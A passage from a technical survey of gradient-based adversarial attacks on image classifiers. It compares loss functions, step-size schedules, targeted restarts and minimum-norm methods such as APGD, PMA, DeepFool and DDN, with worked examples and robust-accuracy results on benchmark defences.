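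Suppose an image has a single pixel value, which the attacker can increase or decrease. Increasing it lowers the true class's logit at a rate of 3 and the runner-up's at a rate of 1, so the margin loss rises at a rate of 2 and the attack increases the value. If the true class's logit soon stops falling, the attack reaches the edge of its budget without causing an error. Decreasing the value might have succeeded, because this raises the runner-up's logit, which may later overtake the true class's. An attack that maximised only the runner-up's logit would have decreased the value.

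Ma and colleagues measure the conflict in a real network using the pixel values on which the two terms have opposite signs. They split these values into two groups according to which term is larger, add up the absolute margin gradient in each group, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. The ratio was much higher for some defences than for a network trained by Mądry's method. On four of the defences with high ratios, raising the runner-up's logit alone was a stronger attack than maximising the full margin loss.

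One cause is label smoothing, a training technique that replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a lower figure and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. This flattens the gradients of the wrong classes' logits. Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without it. For an ordinarily trained network, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but a stronger attack still reduced it to 0%. For an adversarially trained network, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but this gain was an artefact of the attack, since accuracy under the stronger attack barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%.

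The stronger attack was their margin decomposition (MD) attack. It uses only one of the two terms for its first 20 steps, switching terms at each restart, and the full margin loss for the remaining 80. The first stage moves the image to a point where the two terms conflict less. The table shows robust accuracy under MD for five of the 17 defences they tested, including four with strongly imbalanced gradients.

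| Training method | PGD | APGD with DLR | MD | Targeted DLR, every wrong class | Targeted MD, every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 37.53% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 51.82% | 42.16% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Sensible | 60.61% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
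| Mądry's method | 45.32% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.52% | 44.49% |

All four of the other methods score well above Mądry's under PGD, but three of them score below it under MD. Attacking each wrong class in turn lowers the scores further, though it takes about 1,000 steps per image, and decomposition then adds little. Across the 17 defences, targeted MD beat targeted DLR by at most 1.52 points and was slightly worse on five models. A targeted attack keeps pushing towards one wrong class even when the overall gradient favours another direction, which removes much of the problem that decomposition addresses.

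### Rescaling the logits at every step

Yu and Xu proposed a smaller change, which keeps cross-entropy but divides the logits by the gap between the two highest. They call the result MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors":

MIFPE = CE(T · z / Δ), with Δ = s₁ − s₂ and T = 1.

The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Both sets of logits in the worked example become (1.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0), so the true class has a probability of about 0.53 in each case and the gradient does not vanish.

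With 100 steps of PGD, MIFPE left lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on every model Yu and Xu tested. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, cross-entropy left 79.12%, the margin loss 40.07% and MIFPE 40.06%, so avoiding exponentials was enough there. The TRADES model is more informative because its logit gaps are far too small for underflow. On that model, cross-entropy left 55.21%, the margin loss 53.94% and MIFPE 53.22%. A much longer ensemble attack left 53.08%, close to MIFPE's result.

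Yu and Xu attribute such gains to rounding errors, which are proportionally smallest when the rescaled gap is about 1. This explanation fits poorly with one of their own tests, in which the TRADES model's accuracy under PGD was almost the same in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, although 64-bit arithmetic removes most of the rounding error.

Rescaling also changes how the attack divides its upward push among the other classes. With logits of 2.1, 2, 1 and 0, cross-entropy puts about 67% of that push on the runner-up. Dividing by the gap of 0.1 makes the logits 21, 20, 10 and 0, and the runner-up then gets practically all of it. MIFPE therefore behaves like the margin loss close to the decision boundary, but still uses all the logits farther away. This would also explain why, on images where cross-entropy failed in their experiments, the margin dropped almost to zero within a few steps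 and then stayed positive, whereas MIFPE pushed it below zero.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed T with a value recalculated at each step. In their tests this changed robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and on two ImageNet models the fixed value was slightly better.

### The Probability Margin Attack

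Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, took the margin between probabilities instead of logits. Their probability margin loss is p_max − p_y. The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, which gives

∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y ∇CE + p_max ∇(log p_max).

The second part, log p_max, is a targeted cross-entropy that raises the runner-up's probability. The loss combines an untargeted and a targeted cross-entropy, with weights that change during the attack. Equal weights give the ordinary margin loss, since −log p_y + log p_max = z_max − z_y.

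As the attack proceeds, the changing weights put more emphasis on the runner-up class. Let d = p_y − p_max, the true class's probability minus the runner-up's. Compared with cross-entropy, the probability margin loss multiplies the runner-up's weight, relative to the other wrong classes, by (1 + d)/d. When the model is confident, d is near 1 and this factor is about 2. With a logit of 12 for the true class and 4, 2 and 0 for the others, it raises the runner-up's share of the upward push on the wrong classes from 87% to 93%. The factor is 11 when d = 0.1 and grows without limit as d approaches zero, so at the decision boundary the attack follows the margin loss exactly.

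The loss does not solve the underflow problem, though. For logits of 180, 60, 30 and 0 it equals −1, and its gradient, like cross-entropy's, is zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Xie and colleagues tested highly ranked adversarially trained models on which cross-entropy already worked reasonably well, so their results provide little evidence about models with very large logits.

Their full method, the Probability Margin Attack (PMA), takes its two stages from MD. For the first 25 of its 100 steps, it raises p_max or lowers p_y, alternating between restarts, and for the other 75 it maximises p_max − p_y. The main results use a single restart, so the first stage uses only one of the two terms. As the algorithm is written, that term is −p_y, whose gradient has the same direction as cross-entropy's. Splitting the 100 steps among two or five restarts made the attack weaker.

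Xie and colleagues tested 29 models from the top of the RobustBench ℓ∞ rankings: 10 for CIFAR-10, 8 for CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures in 100 classes) and 11 for ImageNet. They first changed only the loss inside ordinary PGD. On all 29 models, the probability margin loss reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss did, by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points over the best of those three. The advantage was largest on ImageNet, which has the most classes.

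The complete attack also beat every other single attack in the comparison on all 29 models, but by at most about 0.2 points. The next strongest were MD, PGD with MIFPE and PGD with alternating losses. Older methods therefore already provided most of the improvement over cross-entropy. PMA's practical advantage is speed, since it came close to AutoAttack in about 3% of the running time.

Xie and colleagues also combined PMA with a targeted version of APGD and called the pair PMA+. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack minus that under AutoAttack, in percentage points. A negative figure means the attack is stronger than AutoAttack.

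| Data set | Models | PMA | PMA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.03 to +0.37 | −0.15 to −0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | +0.06 to +0.31 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.08 to +0.34 | −0.09 to −0.03 |

On its own, PMA was stronger than AutoAttack on two of the 29 models, equally strong on one and weaker on 26. PMA+ was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29, though by small margins, and took about a quarter of the time.

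Adding 15 more attacks to PMA+, for 17 in total, further lowered the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For nine of the ten models, the result was only 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's. For the tenth, which blends the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one, it was 0.99 points lower, so AutoAttack had overstated that model's robust accuracy by at least that much.

### A million images

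PMA needs little computation, so Xie and colleagues could attack far more images than usual. They built a set called CC1M from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web. They removed broken images and icons, then used a statistical filter to discard unusual pictures and keep one million.

The CC1M images have no ImageNet labels, so robust accuracy is undefined for them. Xie and colleagues measured relative robustness, which is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not that label was right. For the top five ImageNet models on RobustBench, it fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on CC1M, and their ranking changed. On CC1M, PGD with cross-entropy gave figures 3.56 to 11.86 points higher than PMA did, so a weak loss overstates robustness more there than on the standard test sets.

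The number of images cannot explain the fall, though Xie and colleagues present it as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. They judged AutoAttack too slow for the full million images and ran it on a random 10,000, where robust accuracy was between 16.3% and 17.6%. Robustness was therefore just as low on a sample no larger than the CIFAR-10 test set. A more likely cause is that many web photographs show scenes that fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When no class fits well, a small perturbation may be enough to change the model's prediction.

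To address this mismatch, they also attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, on the task of choosing the right caption from a batch of 32. Its accuracy without an attack was 73.74%. With an ℓ∞ limit of only 1/255, PGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 26.22% and PMA to 21.16%. MD and PGD with MIFPE both reduced it to 21.32%, so PMA's lead over these two older losses was again under 0.2 points.

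## Step sizes, restarts and target classes

Two attacks that maximise the same loss can produce different robust accuracies if they use different step sizes, starting points or target classes.

### Why a constant step stops helping

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each PGD step changes a pixel value by the full step size, so the attack can keep stepping over a peak of the loss. For example, suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value has risen by 3/255 and falls off evenly on either side. With a step size of 2/255, the total change goes from 0 to 2/255, then alternates between 4/255 and 2/255 however long the attack runs. Very small steps avoid this, but the image then stays close to its starting point and the attack settles on the nearest peak, which may be a low one.

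Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven constant step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained by Mądry's method and by TRADES. The loss levelled off after a few iterations at all but the smallest step sizes, which gave no better final results. Most of the 1,000 iterations therefore added computation without making the attack stronger.

Shrinking the step during the run removes the oscillation. In the example, halving the step to 1 unit lets the value move from 2 to 3. Gowal and colleagues set the schedule in advance, starting with a step size of 0.1 and cutting it to 0.01 after half the iterations and to 0.001 after three quarters. The Probability Margin Attack of Xie and colleagues lowers the step size from 2ε to about zero along a cosine curve in each of its two stages. Neither schedule depends on whether the loss is still rising.

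### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step to the progress of the loss. The user sets only the number of iterations, N. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Take a first gradient step of size 2ε, the full width of the ball, and project the result back into the permitted set.
2. At each later iteration, compute z, the point that an ordinary projected gradient step would reach. Add 0.75 of the move from the current point to z, and 0.25 of the previous move, then project again. The second part is called momentum.
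3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since.
5. After each halving, go back to the best point so far and continue from there.

The checkpoints are fractions of N, rounded up to whole iterations. They start from p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22 and follow the rule

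pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

With N = 100 iterations, APGD's first interval lasts 22 iterations, and each later interval is 3 iterations shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. The checkpoints therefore fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size stays at 2ε after the first checkpoint only if the loss rose in at least 17 of the first 22 steps. If APGD halves the step size at every checkpoint, it is ε/64 after iteration 93.

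The attack explores with its large first steps. In ℓ∞, an ordinary step of 2ε sends every value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its permitted range, so plain PGD would jump between corners of the cube. Momentum makes these jumps smaller. Suppose the limit is 8 units, the perturbation of one value has just risen from −2 to 2, and the gradient now points down. An ordinary step would take the perturbation to −8, but APGD takes it to 2 − 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = −4.5.

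Since the checkpoints scale with N, a longer run also explores for longer. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the first check comes at iteration 220, and the loss rises more slowly than in a short run but ends higher. In the experiment with seven constant step sizes, APGD reached a higher loss than any of them at every run length Croce and Hein tried, from 25 to 1,000 iterations.

They then compared APGD with six versions of PGD on the same 43 ℓ∞ models they had used to compare losses. The six versions used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD lowered robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The best version was picked separately for each model after seeing the results, which made the comparison harder for APGD. Compared with the version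 that did best most often (steps of ε/4 with momentum), APGD lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.9 percentage points more for the three losses, respectively.

The table gives robust accuracy on five of the CIFAR-10 models with cross-entropy. The PGD columns are for the versions without momentum.

| Defence | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
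| "Free" adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

No constant step suits all five models. A step of 2ε is the worst of the three on the first two models and by far the best on the others. APGD did well on the first three without any tuning, but lost by 4.7 and 6.8 points on the last two. Most of its losses were on models where a step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss surface so that steady climbing fails, and that PGD with huge steps succeeds as a kind of informed random search. Targeted attacks reduce the accuracy of the last two models to about 37%, so the step rule is not the main obstacle there.

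The evidence for APGD's step rule comes almost entirely from ℓ∞ experiments. On six models trained for ℓ2 robustness, APGD was again most often the best attack, but the choice of step hardly mattered. For each loss, all seven attacks came within 0.21 points of each other on the CIFAR-10 models and within 0.4 points on the one ImageNet model.

### Targets in place of restarts

An untargeted attack with the margin loss pushes the image towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. Gowal and colleagues show how this can fail, using a single-value input and a three-class classifier. Raising the value brings the second class's logit closer to the true class's, but never above it within the budget. Lowering the value brings the third class's logit above the true class's. A run that starts on the upper side keeps raising the value and ends at the edge of the budget without causing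 an error.

If each side covers half the permitted range, one random start fails half the time, and two random starts both fail a quarter of the time. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed. Random restarts become less efficient as the useful starting region shrinks. If that region covers a tenth of the range, 20 random starts all miss it about 12% of the time.

In a linear classifier, the difference between a wrong class's logit and the true class's logit is a linear function of the image. Within a norm ball, this function has no local maximum below its global maximum, so gradient ascent reaches the global maximum from any starting point. The margin loss is the largest of these differences across all wrong classes, and it can have a separate local maximum for each class. Gowal and colleagues proved that if a classifier is linear throughout the permitted set, and that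 set is convex (as both norm balls are), running one targeted attack per wrong class finds the worst possible perturbation.

They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an error was possible, the ordinary attack with two restarts found one in 96.16% of cases, but this fell to 92.39% when the attacker could reach only one of the two wrong classes. A robust classifier typically leaves few wrong classes within reach, so untargeted restarts work worst on robust models.

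Deep networks are not linear, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed. But adversarially trained networks for colour images are close to linear near test images, and the argument held up for them. With the same computation, MultiTargeted was stronger than PGD on all four CIFAR-10 models they tested, and on three of them it was clearly stronger even when it tried only the two highest-scoring wrong classes.

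MultiTargeted was also stronger on three ImageNet models. Under ordinary PGD, a network with added denoising layers looked more robust than the same network without them, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues expected similar results in ℓ2 but tested only ℓ∞.

Croce and Hein tested two versions of APGD with the DLR loss under both norms. One was untargeted with five random restarts, and the other targeted each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack left a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models. The difference was usually between 1 and 4 points, but it was 11.67 for the feature scattering defence, 11.86 for adversarial interpolation and 12.48 for sensible adversarial training. On the six ℓ2 models it ranged from 0.44 to 2.6 points.

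The targeted attack used 900 iterations per image in this test, against 500 for the untargeted attack. The extra computation probably explains little of the gain, because Gowal and colleagues found the same advantage when both attacks used equal computation. The one exception among the 36 models was a network with discontinuous outputs, on which gradients are unreliable whatever the target. On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine models, by up to 1.41 points, and Gowal and colleagues found the same pattern.

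The computation needed to target every wrong class limits the method when there are many classes. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, but ImageNet has 999, which would take almost 100,000 iterations per image at 100 iterations each.

### Starting points with different outputs

Random restarts can also fail because the starting points may produce almost the same logits, even when they differ in thousands of pixel values. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, *Diversity can be Transferred* measured an average distance of only 0.38 between the logits at random points in the ball.

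Its remedy is output-diversified initialisation (ODI). For each restart, the attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and takes two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits. PGD then runs from there with its usual loss. ODI raised the average distance between the logits at the starting points to 6.41. Each set of weights favours some classes over others, so the restarts first move towards different wrong classes, much as targeted runs do.

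The two extra steps replaced two steps of PGD, so the amount of computation stayed the same. With 20 restarts of 20 steps, ODI lowered the robust accuracy of the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%. It lowered the robust accuracy of an ImageNet model from 43.5% to 42.3%, but that of the MNIST network only from 90.31% to 90.21%.

The attack's main benefit was that it needed less computation. With those 400 gradient evaluations per image on CIFAR-10, it did slightly better than Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD with 180,000. A tuned version of ODI reached 44.00% with 3,000 evaluations, about the same as MultiTargeted with 180,000.

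ODI also improved the minimum-norm Carlini–Wagner attack in ℓ2. With ten restarts, it reduced the average size of the changes the attack found from 0.71 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.58 to 1.32 on ImageNet.

### Conjugate-gradient search

Restarts and targets add variety between runs. The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG), which Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, adds it within a single run by changing the direction of each step. It keeps APGD's initial step size, checkpoints and halving rule, but drops the momentum term. In place of the gradient g it follows a direction s that also contains the previous direction:

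- sₖ = gₖ + β sₖ₋₁
- β = −(gₖ · y) / (sₖ₋₁ · y), where y = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ.

This value of β makes the new direction perpendicular to y, the latest change in the gradient. On a smooth quadratic surface, this prevents each step from undoing the progress of the previous one. Suppose an image has two values, the previous gradient and direction were both (2, 1), and the new gradient is (−1, 3). Then y = (3, −2), β = 9/4 = 2.25 and the new direction is (3.5, 5.25). ACG therefore raises both values, whereas PGD would lower the first and raise the second.

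Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 RobustBench models, using the margin loss and five restarts of 100 iterations. ACG produced lower robust accuracy than APGD on 63 of them, by between 0.14 and 1.18 points on all but one. An iteration requires about the same computation in both attacks, and a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD on about three quarters of the models. They give timings for one model, on which the single ACG run took about 7 minutes and the five APGD runs took 22.

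The reason seems to be that ACG changes its target class during its search. On 42.47% of CIFAR-10 images, the highest-scoring wrong class changed at least once under ACG, compared with 1.36% under APGD. For 96.14% of the images on which only ACG succeeded, it ended up attacking a different class from APGD.

ACG therefore gains some of its strength the same way a targeted attack does, and comparing it only with untargeted APGD exaggerates its advantage. Its largest gain over untargeted APGD was 6.10 points, on a CIFAR-10 network whose training enlarges the distance from each image to the decision boundary. ACG reduced that network's robust accuracy to 44.23%, but Croce and Hein's nine-target APGD had already reduced it to 41.74%, using 900 iterations per image compared with ACG's 500.

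A successor, ReACG, addresses a fault in the formula for β. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that β occasionally reaches about 500. The old direction then outweighs the new gradient, and the attack repeats its last move. When β is large compared with the typical ratio between the entries of g and s, ReACG recomputes it from gradients scaled to length 1 and keeps the new value if it is smaller in magnitude.

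ReACG also uses later checkpoints than APGD, chosen by an automatic parameter search. In a 100-iteration run, they fall at iterations 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the step size stays at 2ε for almost twice as long.

In single runs of 100 iterations on 30 highly ranked RobustBench models, ReACG was stronger than both ACG and APGD on 25 models with the margin loss and on 28 with DLR. Its gain over ACG was at most 0.44 points. The gain was most consistent on ImageNet, where ReACG was the strongest attack on all ten models with both losses. On the CIFAR models, ACG was stronger than ReACG in runs of 400 or more iterations. APGD was strongest mainly on models that blend the outputs of two classifiers. The ACG and ReACG papers report results for ℓ∞ only.

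### Choosing the targets by distance

An attack that can afford only nine targets may pick the wrong nine. The usual choice is the classes with the highest logits, but a class with a low logit may be easier to reach if its logit rises quickly as the image changes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by an estimate of distance instead. For each wrong class j, they compute

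(z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zⱼ‖,

which is the gap between the two logits divided by the rate at which the best small change closes it. Suppose one class trails the true class by 2 with a rate of 1, and another trails by 3 with a rate of 6. The estimated distances are 2 and 0.5, so MALT prefers the second class although its logit is lower.

With the ℓ2 norm in the denominator, the formula gives the exact ℓ2 distance for a linear classifier. For a deep network, it assumes that the gradients change little between the image and the nearest misclassified point. Melamed and colleagues found that a linear approximation predicted the logits fairly well along the path to most adversarial examples, but less well for an image on which AutoAttack had failed. All their attacks used ℓ∞ budgets, and the formula for the exact ℓ∞ distance for a linear classifier has the ℓ1 norm in the denominator instead.

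MALT scores the 100 classes with the highest logits, using one backward pass per class, then runs targeted APGD against the nine closest. Melamed and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet models. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD against the classes with the nine highest logits. Robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT on eight models and the same on the ninth. In two of the ImageNet images on which only MALT succeeded, the classes that it made the model predict had originally ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

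These gains are between one and seven images per model, so the classes with the highest logits are rarely bad targets. The gains are also small enough for chance to matter. On CIFAR-100, reruns of APGD gave slightly different results, and Melamed and colleagues counted an extra success only if MALT had reached a class outside the usual nine.

The time saving is larger. MALT needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack, and it ran about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100 and 5 times faster on ImageNet. Most of the saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other attacks rather than from ranking the targets, which adds 100 passes. On these nine models, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack broke, so the other attacks were unnecessary.

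## Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack swaps the goal and the constraint of a fixed-budget attack:

- fixed budget: maximise the loss L(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model mislabelling x + δ.

*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) explains why the second problem is harder. An attack that leaves a norm ball can return by projection because the ball has a simple shape. The set of misclassified images does not, so no formula gives its nearest point.

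A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran three such attacks and kept the smallest adversarial perturbation found for each image. They used the sizes of these perturbations to calculate that a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group had 56.1% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 24.4% at 1.0. However, a minimum-norm attack must keep refining its perturbation after the first misclassification, whereas a fixed-budget attack can stop there.

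### Searching over the budget

An attacker can turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by repeating it at different budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) starts with a budget of 1 in ℓ2 or 1/255 in ℓ∞, then doubles it after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and a larger one that succeeds. A binary search then narrows the gap.

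Suppose the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that causes an image to be misclassified has length 0.3. The attack succeeds with limits of 1 and 0.5 and fails with a limit of 0.25. Cinà and colleagues allow ten runs in all, and the remaining seven narrow the interval between 0.25 and 0.5 to a width of about 0.002.

The runs have to share the computation, so with 2,000 queries per image, each gets only 200, or about 100 iterations. If a run happens to miss an existing error at a budget of 0.375, the search never goes below 0.375 again, and the final estimate is too high.

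### Stepping to a linearised boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to measure robustness quickly on large data sets. It treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) writes the ℓ2 step as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (|zⱼ − z_y| / ‖w‖2²) · w, with w = ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y.

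Here y is the original class, and j is the wrong class with the smallest estimated distance |zⱼ − z_y| / ‖w‖2. MALT later used the same ratio to choose targets.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest change. For example, suppose an image has only two values, which the attacker changes by a and b, and a two-class model has margin 1 − a(1 + b), ignoring limits on pixel values. At the original image, the margin falls at a rate of 1 as a increases and does not change with b. DeepFool therefore steps to (1, 0), which lies exactly on the true boundary, and a slight overshoot causes an error, ending the attack with a perturbation of length about 1. The nearest boundary point is about (0.72, 0.38), at a distance of 0.818, but DeepFool stops at the first error and does not search for a closer point.

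DeepFool can greatly overestimate the accuracy of robust models under attack. On the network from Mądry's group, Rony and colleagues measured 64.7% robust accuracy with DeepFool at a perturbation limit of 0.5, compared with 56.1% with three attacks combined.

One way to fix this is to continue after reaching the boundary. Zhang and colleagues' MarginAttack alternates a DeepFool-like step to the boundary with a step along it, towards the original image. In the example, a short move from (1, 0) along the boundary's tangent leads to (0.9, 0.1), where the margin is 0.01. The next step to the boundary gives a perturbation of length about 0.91, and further rounds bring the length closer to 0.818.

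At each step, Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), later one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, projects both the current image and the original onto a linear approximation of the decision boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Including the original's projection pulls the search back towards the original image. FAB also steps slightly past the boundary to cause a misclassification, and after each misclassification it moves part of the way back towards the original.

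These steps take a lot of computation. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that FAB needs gradients for every class, so it scales badly to data sets with many classes. The linearisation must also be accurate. Cinà and colleagues found that, on a CIFAR-10 network with discontinuous outputs, DeepFool and FAB usually caused misclassification but used far larger perturbations than other attacks needed.

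### Putting a price on the margin

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack (C&W) replaces the misclassification constraint with a penalty. For an untargeted attack, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖2² + C · max(margin at x′, −κ).

With κ = 0, the usual choice for finding small changes, the second term is zero once the model misclassifies the image. With a larger κ, the attack must find a more confident error.

To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ stays between 0 and 1 for any w, and the attack needs no clipping. However, pixels close to 0 or 1 respond only weakly to changes in w. For example, a pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10, and raising w by 1 increases the pixel value only to 0.985.

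C is hard to choose. In the two-value example, C = 1 puts the minimum at (0.67, 0.33), where the margin is still 0.11 and the model still classifies the input correctly. The minimum reaches the boundary only when C is at least about 1.05. Rony and colleagues warn that if C is too large, the margin term dominates and the attack returns a larger change than necessary. On MNIST, they found the best value ranged from 1/2,048 to 32 depending on the digit. C&W therefore runs a binary search for each image, raising C after a failed run and lowering it after a successful one. The original settings allow nine runs of up to 10,000 iterations each.

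Carlini and Wagner's attack became a standard test after they broke defensive distillation, a prominent defence. Defensive distillation trains a network on class probabilities from an earlier round of training (*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, 2018). In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner showed that the defence had stopped earlier attacks only by making the logits larger. When they scaled the logits down and made two other small changes, a standard attack got 96.4% of MNIST digits misclassified as a chosen class.

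Carlini and Wagner then presented the ℓ2 attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), along with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions (the ℓ0 norm counts the changed values). They advised designers to test especially against the ℓ2 attack, arguing that a defence that stopped it would stop the other two. Later results give this claim little support. Among 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues ranked, the most robust to ℓ2 attacks came twelfth against ℓ∞ attacks.

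Three attacks from 2021 keep the weighted margin term but adjust its weight during a single run. They draw on the theory of Lagrange multipliers, in which the right weight puts the minimum exactly on the boundary. In the example, that weight is 1.05, which C&W would need repeated runs to find.

- Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) alternates between changing the image and changing the weight. The weight rises while the model is right and falls once it errs.
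- Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) does the same but reduces the norm in a separate step. This helps in ℓ∞, where the norm's gradient involves only the largest entry. For a change of (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), such a step can lower the largest entries together and give (0.25, 0.25, 0.1).
- The augmented Lagrangian attack (ALMA) adds a penalty on top of the multiplier and steepens it if the margin is not falling fast enough.

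### Letting the radius follow the outcome

Rony and colleagues avoided the weight altogether with their Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN). The gradient sets only the direction of the change, and a simple rule sets its length. Each iteration works as follows:

1. From the current image, take a step of length α in the direction that raises cross-entropy fastest.
2. Multiply the radius by 0.95 if the model mislabels the current image, or by 1.05 if it does not.
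3. Rescale the total change so that its length equals the new radius, and clip the pixel values.

The radius starts at 1, and the attack returns the smallest successful change. The table follows a run on the two-value example, with α = 1 throughout. (In practice α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.)

| Iteration | Radius | Change (a, b) | Margin | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | (1.050, 0) | −0.050 | wrong |
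| 2 | 0.998 | (0.921, 0.383) | −0.274 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.948 | (0.836, 0.447) | −0.209 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.900 | (0.787, 0.438) | −0.131 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.855 | (0.749, 0.413) | −0.058 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.812 | (0.715, 0.386) | +0.009 | right |
| 7 | 0.853 | (0.755, 0.397) | −0.055 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.810 | (0.715, 0.382) | +0.012 | right |

The original image is classified correctly, so the radius first grows to 1.05, which takes the image just past the point where DeepFool stopped. There the gradient also depends on b, so the direction turns. The margin falls even though the perturbation is shorter. The radius keeps shrinking until iteration 6, when it drops below the true minimum of 0.818 and the attack fails. The radius then grows again.

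From here on, successes and failures alternate. One decrease and one increase together multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful radius is 0.25% smaller than the last. After about 32 more iterations, the smallest successful radius is 0.82. Rony and colleagues chose the factor of 0.95 so that 100 iterations could shrink the radius from 1 to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that an image file with 256 levels per value can store.

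DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to other norms with the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which uses the margin instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds an error, FMN estimates the radius it needs as

ε = ‖δ‖ + margin / (dual norm of the margin's gradient).

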